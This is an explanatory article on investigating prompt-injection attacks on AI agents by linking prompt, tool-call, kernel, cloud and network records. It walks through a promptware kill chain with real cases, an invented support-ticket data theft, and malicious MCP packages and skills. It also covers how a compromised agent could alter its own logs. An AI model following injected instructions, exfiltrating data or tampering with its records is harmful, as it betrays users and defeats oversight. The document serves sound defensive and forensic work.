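# Reconstructing multi-stage attacks on AI agents from prompt records and infrastructure logs

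## How an attack on an AI agent unfolds and where it leaves traces

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can open files, run shell commands, query databases and call cloud services, and companies use agents to write code, answer customers and sort email. Because an agent takes in text from many sources and can change things, an attacker who supplies the right text can sometimes make it steal data or alter a system. The traces of such an attack are scattered across the log of prompts and tool calls, the cloud provider's audit log, the operating system's event records and the network logs, which engineers collectively call telemetry. Reconstructing an attack means linking these traces into one causal chain, from the attacker's text to the harm.

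### The agent loop

The language model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, or tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and passes back the result.

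Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own computer:

1. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call.
3. If it is a tool call, the software runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt.
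4. The software sends the longer prompt to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model returns an answer with no tool call in it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model may first request a shell command that prints the file. The software runs the command and returns the file's text under the same call identifier as the request. The model can then use that text to write the edit.

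The contents of that file are now in the same prompt as the user's words. One message from the user can set off hundreds of tool calls. When a conversation grows too long, Codex swaps the older items for a shorter replacement, so the last prompt of a session may no longer contain the sentence that started an attack.

Who holds the records also depends on where a tool runs. Anthropic runs web search and its code-execution tool on its own servers, so the customer's machines have no process or file access to log for them. Many other tools come from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for an agent to list and call outside tools. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of third-party MCP servers at over 20,000 by mid-2026. Codex's sandbox restricts the files and network that its own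 shell commands can reach, but it does not cover these servers.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions against the wishes of the developer or the user. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how people build such attacks, divides what a model reads into the developer's system prompt, the user's message, and data such as web pages, documents, stored memory and tool results. The model should follow instructions from the developer and the user, and treat the data only as material to work on. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text into the message. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in the data, and the user is the victim.

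Nothing inside the model enforces that division. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) explains that a model processes system prompts, user messages and retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. The model therefore receives an instruction in a customer's email in much the same form as an instruction from the developer. Vendors publish rankings of which channels a model should obey, and Damianakis and Psounis place tool outputs, web pages, uploaded files and MCP tool descriptions at the bottom, with no authority. Models learn that ranking in training but don't follow it reliably.

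Indirect injection is the more dangerous kind in practice, because one poisoned page can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

Injection is different from jailbreaking, though people often confuse them. Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce something its safety training would normally make it refuse. The two can occur together, but an attack on an agent may need no jailbreak. If the injected text asks for something the agent does every day, such as reading a file, safety training gives the model no reason to refuse.

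### What a prompt filter does

The usual first defence is a prompt filter, which checks text entering or leaving a model and flags or blocks suspected attacks. The filter may be a trained classifier, a set of hand-written rules or a second language model. It typically gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert when the score is above a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text.

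Filters are popular because an operator can put one in front of an existing agent without redesigning anything, and users rarely notice it. However, Nassi and colleagues rate the upkeep as high because attackers keep finding new wordings and encodings. These have included pictures made of text characters, invisible Unicode characters, and instructions inside images that a text filter never processes. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which breaks injections into swappable components, points out that an attacker can change every word and keep the intended chain of actions, so a filter that matches strings would find no match.

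An input filter also runs before the model replies, so it can estimate whether a support ticket looks like an attack but cannot check the tool call that would confirm or rule out an attack. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that defenders can contain prompt injection but not solve it. OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said so publicly since late 2025. If they are right, some injected text will get through any filter, and defenders need records of what happened afterward.

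### The promptware kill chain

In computer security, a kill chain models an intrusion as a series of steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice or interrupt it. Nassi and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in January 2026. They define "promptware" as any input that exploits a model to trigger malicious activity with the application's permissions. Their first version had five stages. Their revision of 10 February (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) has seven because it adds reconnaissance and makes command and control a separate stage. The examples below all come from their survey of known cases.

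1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the model's context. In AgentFlayer (August 2025) it arrived in a Jira ticket that the coding assistant Cursor read.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its safety training or the application's limits. Morris II, an email worm that researchers built in 2024, did this with a role-play prompt.
3. Reconnaissance: the text makes the model reveal which files, tools and services are within reach. A demonstration called APwT (August 2024) probed the application in this way and chose its next steps from the answers.
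4. Persistence: the instruction outlives the session. In SpAIware (September 2024) a web page caused ChatGPT to store an attacker's instruction in its long-term memory.
5. Command and control: the agent fetches new orders from the attacker. In ZombAI (October 2024) a stored memory sent ChatGPT to GitHub issues for updated commands.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or systems. Email assistants under the control of Morris II put copies of its prompt into outgoing mail.
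7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they came for. In November 2024 somebody talked Freysa, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, into transferring about $47,000.

None of the 36 incidents and studies the authors analysed had all seven stages. Nine reached five stages, thirteen reached four, eleven reached three and three reached two. Reconnaissance is optional because an attacker who knows the target can plan the steps in advance. Command and control requires persistence first, and only two of the 36 cases achieved it through prompts. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026), a plain-language essay, describes two full attacks, neither of which includes reconnaissance or command and control.

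The attacks have grown longer. No case from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of 12 did in 2024, as did 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. Many of these cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the figures are better evidence of what is possible than of what attackers usually do.

A stage helps an investigator reconstruct an attack only if it leaves traces in a log. *ChainWatch* (2026) proposes a six-stage chain for agents that use MCP and lists observable signs for each stage. These include rapid sampling of the available tools, instruction-like text in a tool's output, a shift from reading to writing, calls that cross from one MCP server to another, and a read followed by a network transfer. It places reconnaissance and a period of innocent-looking behaviour before the injection, whereas Nassi and colleagues place reconnaissance after it. Either order seems plausible, depending on the attacker,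 so an investigator shouldn't force the evidence to fit one of them.

The traces of an attack can also move from one kind of log to another partway through. In attacks on Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and on the coding agent Devin, the injected text got code running, and conventional malware then took over persistence and remote control. From that point, the attack ran outside the prompt layer and could be traced only through machine and network records.

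### An invented example: the support ticket

The following attack is invented, including its numbers. Later sections return to it.

A company runs a support agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own processes and files. An employee asks the agent to summarise a customer's ticket, which contains a hidden instruction. The company's prompt filter gives the ticket a score of 0.41, below the alert threshold of 0.80, so the text goes through. Three seconds later the agent calls its shell tool, and within 41 seconds of the start a database has been sent outside the company.

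| Time | Event | Record that holds it | What is missing from that record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | The agent reads the ticket; the filter scores it 0.41 | Prompt log and filter log | Any effect on files, accounts or data |
| 4 s | The agent calls a shell tool | Tool-call log | What the command did once it was running |
| 4 s | A process reads a credential file | Operating-system events | The ticket, and the reason for the read |
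| 6 s | A cloud identity lookup uses that credential | Cloud audit log | The agent session and the process that read the file |
| 40 s | A database goes to outside storage | Cloud audit log | The task the agent was supposed to be doing |
| 41 s | A DNS query goes out for an unknown domain | Network log | The instruction behind the query |

DNS turns domain names into network addresses, and programs query it all day. The identity lookup returns the account a credential belongs to.

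In the kill chain, the ticket is initial access and the export is the action on objective. The identity lookup looks like reconnaissance, though it happened through the cloud service rather than through the model's answers. The evidence doesn't show whether the DNS query was command and control, a second route for stolen data, or traffic from an unrelated program.

Each row could also record normal activity. Support agents that have a shell use it, and programs are meant to read credential files. An export may be a scheduled backup to a supplier's storage. An analyst who has only the cloud audit log sees permitted calls made with a valid credential, and one who has only the prompt log sees an odd ticket that scored below the threshold.

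Harmless and malicious sessions also look alike in real recordings. King and colleagues recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent running in containers, some with attacks and some without, and logged an average of about 3,500 operating-system events per session. Even on the features that best separate the two groups, the median harmless session matched the median malicious one. The groups differed at the 90th percentile and above.

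In the table, prompts, model messages, tool descriptions and tool calls belong to the application layer. Processes, file accesses and network connections belong to the kernel layer, the part of the activity visible to the operating system. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a semantic gap between these layers, since an agent turns a very general instruction into low-level actions and only the actions are visible to the operating system. For example, two processes can read the same credential file in the same way, one because the employee asked for it and the other because of an instruction in the ticket.

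Application records also have a gap. King and colleagues describe an MCP package that an attacker has tampered with. The package does its advertised job while also reading credentials, writing them to a hidden file and sending them to an outside server. Because the user asked for legitimate work, a check on the prompt finds nothing wrong.

Even a complete set of records can look harmless until somebody connects them. *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an external email that contains a malicious instruction. A planning agent reads the email and calls a second agent, which retrieves employees' addresses from a staff database. A third agent then sends messages to those employees through Gmail. Viewed separately, the query, the calls between agents and the emails in this phishing campaign all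 resemble normal office work.

### Did the text reach the model, and did the agent act on it?

A defender has to answer both questions separately. An injected instruction can reach the model and still fail, because the model may refuse it or another control may stop the action. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions that Damianakis and Psounis collected from two public contests achieved their objective. Contest entries are not a sample of real attacks, but this low rate is a good reason not to treat every injection in a prompt log as a breach. A session with no injection in its prompt log may still be compromised, since the tampered package can steal credentials without putting any hostile text in front of the model.

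King and colleagues use this distinction to label sessions. They label a session malicious only if the recorded evidence contains the attack's effect. A session is latent if the agent used the poisoned item but no such effect appeared, and dormant if the poisoned item was loaded but the agent never used it. They then tested how much the labels affect detectors' AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless session (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Counting latent sessions as attacks changed AUROC by between −0.045 and +0.010, while counting dormant sessions too lowered it by 0.081 to 0.179. This drop is roughly what one would expect, since a dormant session contains a threat but little or no hostile behaviour to detect.

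For the support ticket, the prompt log is enough to answer the first question. It shows that the ticket's text, including the hidden instruction, went to the model at 1 s, and the filter's score of 0.41 doesn't change that. The second question is harder to answer because an investigator would have to show that the shell command at 4 s came from the ticket and not from the employee's request, and that the process the command started read the credential that appeared in the cloud two seconds later.

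## Which records to keep, and what each can show

An investigator can answer that second question only with records from several programs, and logging must have been switched on before the attack. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, by Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, describes a gap that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found when it started monitoring its own agents. An application log could hold an agent's final API call without the prompt, document or tool result that had led to it.

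### The records, layer by layer

The table lists the records in order from the prompt outward to the network. The "proves" column assumes that the component worked correctly and that nobody changed the record afterward.

| Layer | Fields to keep | Component that writes it | What it proves | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and retrieved content | Time, session, full text, source of each item, document identifier | The agent's software, or a gateway (a server that relays model traffic) | The software sent this text to the model | Whether the model acted on it |
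| Model output | Text, tool requests, exact model version, response identifier, reason the model stopped | The agent's software or a gateway | The model gave this answer or asked for this action | Why it did so, and whether the action ran |
| Tool calls and tool descriptions | Call identifier, tool name, arguments, result, the description and version of each tool on offer | The agent's software; an MCP server for its own side | The software made this request and got this result | What else the tool did while it ran |
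| Policy decisions and refusals | Rule and version, score, threshold, verdict, call identifier, name of any approver | Prompt filter, permission check or approval screen; a refusal is in the model output | A control allowed or stopped this step, or the model declined it | Whether the text was an attack, and anything that bypassed the control |
| Identity and cloud API calls | Account, credential identifier, operation, resource, source address, outcome | The cloud provider | The provider accepted or rejected this call from this credential | The person, agent or instruction behind the call |
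| Processes, files and system calls | Host, container, process and its start time, parent process, command line, file path | A sensor that collects events from the operating system | This process ran and opened this file | The purpose, and anything on another company's servers |
| Network and DNS | Source, destination, port, bytes sent, domain name, DNS answer | Firewall or network sensor; DNS server | A machine looked up this name or sent this much data to this address | The contents of encrypted traffic |

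A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data.

An agent's prompt mixes text from many sources, so a log that stores it as one long string is hard to search. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates artifacts, such as a document or a tool result, from occurrences, such as a retrieval or a tool call. A log with these typed records can give the support ticket one identifier and list every session that read it. The log should also include reads and writes of long-term memory, because an instruction like SpAIware's arrives in one session and can take effect in another.

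Tool descriptions belong in the log because they are also part of the model's input, and an MCP server can change a tool's description without changing its name. Levine and colleagues also recommend an inventory of each agent's owner, exact model version, tools, connected services and the origin of its components. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that relays requests between applications and model providers. A list of models alone would not have shown a company which of its applications used the package. Gateway traffic doesn't give a complete inventory either, since Datadog found that some of its own agents contacted model providers directly.

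A refusal in the log does not prove that an attack failed. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious skill, a package of instructions and commands for the coding agent Claude Code. When Datadog's researchers reproduced the attack, the skill's commands ran while the software was still preparing the prompt and sent a GitHub credential to the attacker's destination. The model then read the skill and refused to run it. Someone who checked only the model's input and output would have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked.

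Cloud records show which credential was used, but an agent often uses a developer's credential or shares one with other programs. An engineer's token in an audit log therefore doesn't prove that the engineer did anything. Levine and colleagues distinguish the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service authenticated. For the support ticket, these are the employee, the support agent, and whichever account the credential belongs to.

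Because of the semantic gap, none of these records contains the reason for an action. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates different kinds of record on how well they show six things: where a risk entered, how it developed, whether it persisted, whether it spread to other agents, what triggered the dangerous action and what harm followed. Ordinary logs get partial marks for entry, persistence and harm, and none for the other three. Tracing, which follows a request from one component to the next, gets partial marks on all six.

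The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, and gave full marks only to the format they propose. But they seem right to rate ordinary logs low on showing why an agent acted. The closest thing to a reason in any log is the model's written reasoning, which is also model output and may not match what determined the action.

### A minimum set

An investigator can find the minimum set of records by taking the support-ticket attack and removing one record at a time. Without the ticket's text, the investigator can't trace the strange shell command to its source. Without the tool call's arguments, they can't tell whether the agent asked for the credential or the command did more than the agent asked. Without the process events, they can't place the credential read inside the agent's container. Without the cloud audit log, they can't prove that the export happened.

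The path survives without the filter's score, and also without the DNS query, whose meaning was uncertain anyway. That leaves the following set for an agent that runs on a company's own machines:

- the user's request, and the text and source of everything else that entered the prompt
- every tool call, with its identifier, arguments, result and the tool description in force at the time
- process starts, reads of credential files and outgoing connections, each with its container and parent process
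- cloud audit events for identity lookups and for reads, changes and exports of sensitive data
- on every record, the time and whatever session, person, agent or account identifier the component has

Cloud logging settings need checking in advance, because cloud providers commonly don't log individual file reads until the customer turns that logging on.

Some agents need records beyond the minimum set. If an agent answers customers, its replies can carry stolen data out, so the company must keep them too. If a tool runs on a supplier's servers, the company depends on its own record of the tool call and whatever logs the supplier agrees to provide. On a machine without a sensor, the network log may be the only independent record of what happened, in which case the company must keep it. Filter verdicts are worth keeping in any case, because they take up little space and a company can't measure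 what its filter missed without them.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software a common format for records of its own activity. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and named fields. Spans that share a trace identifier belong to the same trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out the fields for an agent's main operations:

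- A model call must have the type of operation and the provider's name. It should also have the conversation identifier when one is available, the model that answered and an identifier for the response.
- A retrieval can have the identifier of the data source. The list of retrieved documents is optional, and the format asks only for each document's identifier and relevance score, so an operator who turns the list on may still not have the text.
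- A tool execution should have the tool's name and, where available, its description and the tool-call identifier. Arguments and results are optional.

A tool request and its result share a tool-call identifier, so an analyst can match them without comparing timestamps. The conversation identifier is less dependable because libraries fill it in only when it is readily available, and developers who manage the conversation history in their own code may have to add it themselves.

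By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out system instructions, inputs and outputs, because such text is large and sensitive. For the support ticket, a default installation would record that the agent called a shell tool at 4 s, but not the ticket's text or the command. Operators can choose to record this content. OpenTelemetry considers storing it in the spans suitable for test environments. For production, it recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference in the span.

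OpenTelemetry has specific fields for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) that record the method name, the protocol version, the session identifier and the address of any resource the agent reads. MCP requests can also carry trace identifiers, so that the server's spans join the agent's trace.

OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing, and field names can change until there is a stable release. OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for the conventions on 5 May 2026 and moved the definitions there in June, with version 1.42.0 of its core conventions. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the new repository had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August 2026.

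That instability can cause searches to miss records. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose code follows version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep emitting the old fields unless the user opts in to the new ones. An older agent may therefore record the provider under `gen_ai.system` while a newer one in the same company uses `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a query for one name misses the other agent. Wang advises companies to pin the version they use and test which fields actually arrive.

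OpenTelemetry's older text advised against recording tool definitions by default, but its *Gen AI* page now advises leaving out only their non-required properties. An attacker can put instructions in a tool's description, so a defender should check that the software records it.

Policy decisions fit less well. The same page lists evaluation fields for a name, a score, a label and an explanation, so a company could store its filter's score of 0.41 there. But it would have to add its own fields for the threshold of 0.80 and for the name of anyone who approved a tool call.

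### How far the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework covers agents

Security teams usually search their records in a SIEM (security information and event management system), a central store that collects logs and joins alerts. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) gives records from different products the same field names, so one query can cover logins, process starts, DNS queries and cloud calls. According to VentureBeat, OCSF is of interest for AI because security teams increasingly ask what an agent did across several systems, as well as what text it produced.

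According to AWS, version 1.8.0 of the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), dated 16 March 2026, added an `ai_operation` profile, a set of extra fields that can be attached to existing types of event. The profile includes an object for the model and another for the context of a message, including token counts and each participant's role. lmodel's *Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF)*, an unofficial version of the schema from a development build of 1.9.0, describes the profile as covering model operations, retrieval systems and agent activities.

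OCSF therefore has fields for the model and the messages, but tool calls fit less well. OWASP, a non-profit software security organization, has published a mapping that records a tool call as "API Activity", the event type for creating, reading, updating and deleting things through an API. The mapping's sample record names an MCP database server as the service and "tools/call" as the operation. It puts the agent in the user field, with the type "AI Agent", which leaves no room there for the employee who asked for the work. The sample also lists its schema version as 1.0.0, which came well before the AI profile.

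A fixed set of columns also won't hold every tool argument, because the arguments have a different structure on every call, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out. It is probably practical to record the agent's activity in OpenTelemetry's format and translate it into OCSF for the SIEM, keeping the original trace and tool-call identifiers in the translated record. The company then has to choose its own fields for tool descriptions and approvals, and document them so that its queries stay consistent.

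### Agent logs and kernel records

The agent's software writes the tool-call log, which records each request the software made and the result that came back. If the tool is a shell, one command may start an interpreter that starts several other programs, but the log has a single entry for all of it. The operating system's kernel handles each process start and file access, so a sensor that collects kernel events can record them even if the agent's software reports nothing.

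*Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, from Help Net Security, reports early data from Sysdig, which sells a sensor of this kind, showing about seven processes in the kernel for every action that an agent writes in its log. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a vendor's product announcement that gives no sample size or method. Ordinary software routinely starts helper processes, and a harmless command that runs a project's tests could easily start more than seven, so the figure doesn't mean that agents hide six actions out of seven.

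The kernel record is better evidence of what ran on the machine than the agent's log. With the tampered MCP package, for example, the theft would appear in the kernel events but not in the tool-call log. But in the support-ticket example, only the prompt log contains the hidden instruction. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, argues that an agent's own account of what it did is useful context but "not evidence", which is too strong if it applies to the whole log.

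### Full text, hashes and references

Some companies would rather not store prompts and could store hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Identical texts have identical hashes, and changing one character produces a completely different hash. With hashes alone, an investigator could confirm that two sessions read the same ticket, but couldn't read an instruction hidden in it or recognise a reworded copy of that instruction. Somebody therefore has to keep a readable copy of any content that comes from outside the company.

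The span can hold a reference to the message text, which is kept in separate storage, and a hash to confirm that the stored copy hasn't changed. OpenTelemetry lets a company's own code edit messages before they are stored, for example to remove personal data. The stored text can then differ from what the model received, so the record should note any edit.

Storing the full prompt at every step is wasteful, because each prompt repeats the conversation so far. If each step adds *k* tokens, then after *n* steps the log holds

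*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

With 1,000 new tokens per step, storing the full prompt at each of 100 steps takes 5.05 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Storing each item once and keeping an ordered list of the items in the prompt for every model call takes much less space. The list must reflect any shortening of the conversation. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the ticket was still in the prompt when the model generated the shell call. Storing only one copy of each version of the system prompt also saves space, since system prompts made up 69% of all input tokens in the traces that Datadog analysed, according to Levine and colleagues.

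Kernel events are numerous too. King and colleagues recorded an average of about 3,500 per session. At that rate, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would collect about 35 million events daily. It could store fewer by keeping all process starts and outgoing connections but only the file events that involve credentials or sensitive data. It would then have no file events from an attack on any other file.

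Many monitoring systems save space by keeping only a random sample of their traces. This is fine for measuring response times, but a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any single attack. Tool calls and prompts from outside sources should be exempt from sampling.

### Secrets, readers and retention time

Prompts and outputs accumulate personal data and secrets, which makes a full-text log valuable to attackers. Levine and colleagues found email addresses and other personal details in both prompts and outputs when they reviewed Datadog's own traces.

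Credentials are easier to handle, because an investigator rarely needs the actual value. The logging software can replace a password with a note of its type, where it appeared and where it went, along with a keyed hash. The hash is computed with a secret key, so a thief who gets the log but not the key can't test guesses against it. The same password always produces the same hash, so an investigator can still follow it from a tool result into a later tool call.

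Personal data is hard to remove safely because an injected instruction may sit in the middle of a customer's letter, and a program that deletes too much can delete the instruction too. It makes more sense to keep the letter intact for a limited time and restrict who can open it. An engineer fixing a slow tool needs timings and error codes, not the text of the letter. An investigator can get the text for a particular case, and the store should log each time someone opens the text.

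Language models also read logs, often to score or summarise an agent's work. An injected instruction remains in the stored conversation, so it can reach that model too. Levine and colleagues describe a judge, a model that scores another agent, reading a conversation that contains an instruction to approve an unsafe response. The instruction could change the score, but the judge had no tools and could not act on the user's behalf. Any model that reads security logs should have the same restriction. Its filter alerts also need separate treatment, because it is expected to read stored attacks.

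OpenTelemetry sets no retention time, as Wang notes, so each company must choose its own. The support-ticket attack took 41 seconds, but an instruction in an agent's long-term memory could go unused for weeks, and the company may discover the theft even later. Prompt text is the most sensitive and bulkiest part of the records, while identifiers, hashes, account names and tool names take up little space. Companies can reasonably delete the text sooner and keep the smaller records longer, as long as an alert stops deletion for every session it involves.

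The layers in the minimum set also need similar retention periods. If process events expire after a week and prompts after a year, then for most of that year the company can read the ticket but can't determine what the agent did with it.

### Keeping records outside the agent's reach

An agent that is following an attacker's instructions still has all its normal permissions. It could alter anything its account can write to, which may include its session transcript, its memory files, logs in its working directory and the settings that control what its software records. A malicious tool that runs under the same account has the same reach. For this reason, a company should write its records outside the agent's reach, and do so as events happen instead of collecting them at the end of a session. This comes down to a few requirements:

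- The agent's account can add records to the central store but cannot change or delete them.
- The kernel sensor runs outside the agent's container, and the agent has no administrator rights over it.
- None of the agent's credentials can change the settings of the cloud audit log or the place where it is stored.
- Someone gets an alert when records stop arriving from an agent that is still running.

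Sysdig claims that its kernel record is safe from tampering by a compromised agent. For any product of this kind, that can be true only if the agent does not control the machine the sensor runs on.

A store can also make later changes detectable by including in each record a hash of the previous one. Changing or removing a record then breaks the chain, and anyone with a trusted copy of the latest hash can detect the break. Wang and colleagues found that few of the works they reviewed reported such tamper-evident traces. Their collection is curated rather than exhaustive and consists mostly of academic papers, so commercial practice may be better.

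Their survey treats how a record was created separately from how it is protected against modification. This matters because a secure store also preserves false records. If a tampered tool returns a false result, the agent's software will log it, and every later check will confirm that nobody has changed the log entry. Each important step therefore needs at least one record from a component that the agent doesn't control. In the support-ticket attack, the kernel sensor provides one for the credential read, and the cloud provider's audit log provides one for the export.

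## Linking the records of one agent session

To link two records from different logs, an investigator needs something they share, such as an identifier, process, credential, piece of text or time. The investigator can miss a record that belongs to the attack, or make a false link by attaching one that belongs to something else.

The five methods below are ordered from most to least precise in identifying a single action when everything works. Most investigations need several methods, because an attack usually crosses a boundary where at least one fails.

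### Trace identifiers

Investigators can join records by exact match on a trace identifier, provided that every component logs the identifier and passes it on. The usual format is W3C Trace Context, a web standard. Its main field, `traceparent`, contains one number for the whole trace and another for the operation that sent the request. Investigators can use the second number to tell which of two tool calls in a session led to a particular database query.

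The identifier can survive an MCP call if the software on both sides supports it. The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 reserves the name `traceparent` in `_meta`, the request's metadata, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) leaves the field optional. According to the proposal for this change, using different names for the field would break traces. Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that a fixed name lets a trace follow a tool call from the agent's application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next.

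Developers may still have to link client and server traces themselves. An MCP client and server produce separate traces by default, according to Langfuse, which makes a tracing tool for language-model applications. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* says the protocol's Ruby library passes the trace fields through unchanged and leaves the developer to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has a function that adds the current trace context to outgoing MCP requests. The simplest way to check the link is to make a test call and look for the same trace identifier in the client's and server's records.

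The July revision also removed an identifier that defenders may have used to link requests. A server could previously issue an `Mcp-Session-Id`, which the client had to send with every later request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists both this header and the protocol's own sessions as removed. A shared connection does not reliably link requests, because a client may send unrelated requests over it. Request numbers are also unreliable, because a number only has to differ from those of the sender's unanswered requests and can therefore recur. If a response stream breaks, the client must also resend the request under a new number, so one intended action can appear twice in the log.

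Queues and background jobs often lose the trace identifier. If an agent queues a job, the program that later picks it up has the identifier only if somebody stored it with the job. MCP's Tasks extension creates a similar problem because a server can answer a tool call with a handle for work that continues after the call. The server should log that handle with the original trace identifier.

A trace identifier is also only as reliable as the software that writes it. A tampered MCP server could omit the identifier or copy one from another session. Programs started by a shell command usually don't have one, so the investigator needs process records for them.

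### Process descent within a container

The operating system tracks which process started which. If the agent starts a shell and the shell starts a program that reads a credential file, the read belongs to the agent's process tree. A container puts a boundary around the tree, because no process outside the container can descend from the container's first process. The process number alone is a poor key for matching records, since the system reuses numbers and two containers can each have a process 12. A safer key combines the container, the process number and the start time.

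King and colleagues used this method to record the sessions in their collection, ACE. Each session had its own container, in which strace, a program that records system calls, followed the first process and all its descendants. To test whether events could end up in the wrong session's log, they ran 30 sessions, three at a time. Each ran a script that put a unique tag into its command lines, file paths and written data. The tracers recorded 8,240 events, and no session's log contained another session's tag.

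Only 720 of the recorded lines contained a tag, so the tags tested only part of the log directly. Twenty times a second, a separate monitor on the host checked which container each process belonged to, and it found no errors either. The test used synthetic scripts rather than real agents. The result is still convincing, because each tracer could follow only its own container's processes and wrote to its own file. But the result concerns only which session an event belongs to, and an investigator also wants to know which tool call caused the event.

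King and colleagues exclude several common setups:

- agents that run directly on a shared host, without a container or similar wrapper
- long-running agents that started before the sensor did
- agents inside code editors and desktop applications

They also assume nobody interferes with the tracer, although a malicious agent in the same container could in principle try to detach it. The attempt would appear in the log, but their detectors did not use that signal.

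Tracing the processes descended from an agent fails when the agent gets an already running program to do the work. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a malicious script and an entry for cron, the Linux service that starts programs at set times. An hour later, cron runs the script, which connects to the attacker. The script's parent process is cron, and the agent may have exited by then. When a long-running service handles many users' sessions in one process, its process tree is complete but mixes all the users' work together.

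### Credentials and agent identities

A cloud audit log identifies the credential behind each call but contains no process numbers from the company's machines. If the company issues a new credential for every session and records which session received it, it can trace every cloud call made with that credential to that session, however long the delay.

Even if an attacker copies the credential and uses it from another computer, the investigator can still trace it to the session it leaked from. The credential alone doesn't show whether the agent or the attacker made a particular call, but the source address may help to distinguish them.

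Linking records by credential works less well when agents share a service account. If twelve agents and a nightly backup all use one account, the credential only narrows the source of an export to thirteen candidates. Sharing is easy with Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers that run as local processes, because the specification directs them to take credentials from their environment, where the same credential may be available to several sessions. An MCP client's self-reported name is no substitute for a credential, because nobody verifies it and the specification advises against relying on it for security decisions.

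### Matching content

If an unusual string in a tool result appears again in the arguments of a later tool call, the model probably copied it. Matching content is weaker evidence than an identifier, but unlike an identifier, it can be evidence that the tool result influenced the later call. For example, a trace identifier can establish that a ticket was in the prompt when the model requested a shell command. If the command also contains a storage address that appears in the ticket and nowhere else in the prompt, the investigator has evidence that the ticket influenced the command.

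A match on a rare string is stronger evidence than a match on a common one such as `README.md`, because a long random identifier should appear in only one session. MCP no longer has protocol sessions, so a server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, such as a shopping basket identifier, which the model passes back in later calls. These handles can be useful for matching records.

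A defender can also plant a rare string. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes such "canaries" for finding the operator behind an agent that causes harm. An authorised party and the company that hosts the model can use the canary to recover the originating session and account. This works across an outside service, where the investigator has no process records, but it depends on the model company's help and on what its logs contain.

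A match can fail if the data is encoded, compressed or paraphrased, or if the log removes secrets or shortens long values. King and colleagues' tracer, for example, kept at most 256 bytes of each argument.

Another component can change a tool call after the model has written it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 102 failed runs. A language model judging each whole record attributed 97 of the failures to the agent's model. A protocol that checked the path of the call agreed much better with the reference labels, at a kappa of 0.77 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The runs were failures rather than attacks, but an investigator should likewise compare the command in the agent's log with the one the operating system started.

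### Closeness in time

When two records share nothing else, an investigator can check whether one came soon after the other. This method is almost always available because nearly every record has a timestamp, but unrelated events on a busy machine can also occur close together. The method also fails when there is a long delay between steps of an attack, as in the cron example.

Clock error makes it even harder to link records by time. The agent's log and the kernel sensor can use the same clock if they are on the same machine, but the cloud provider has its own. If each of two clocks may be wrong by up to 0.1 s, the recorded gap between two events may be wrong by up to 0.2 s in either direction, and an effect can appear to precede its cause. To avoid losing real links, the investigator has to extend a 0.5 s window by 0.2 s at each end, to 0.9 s.

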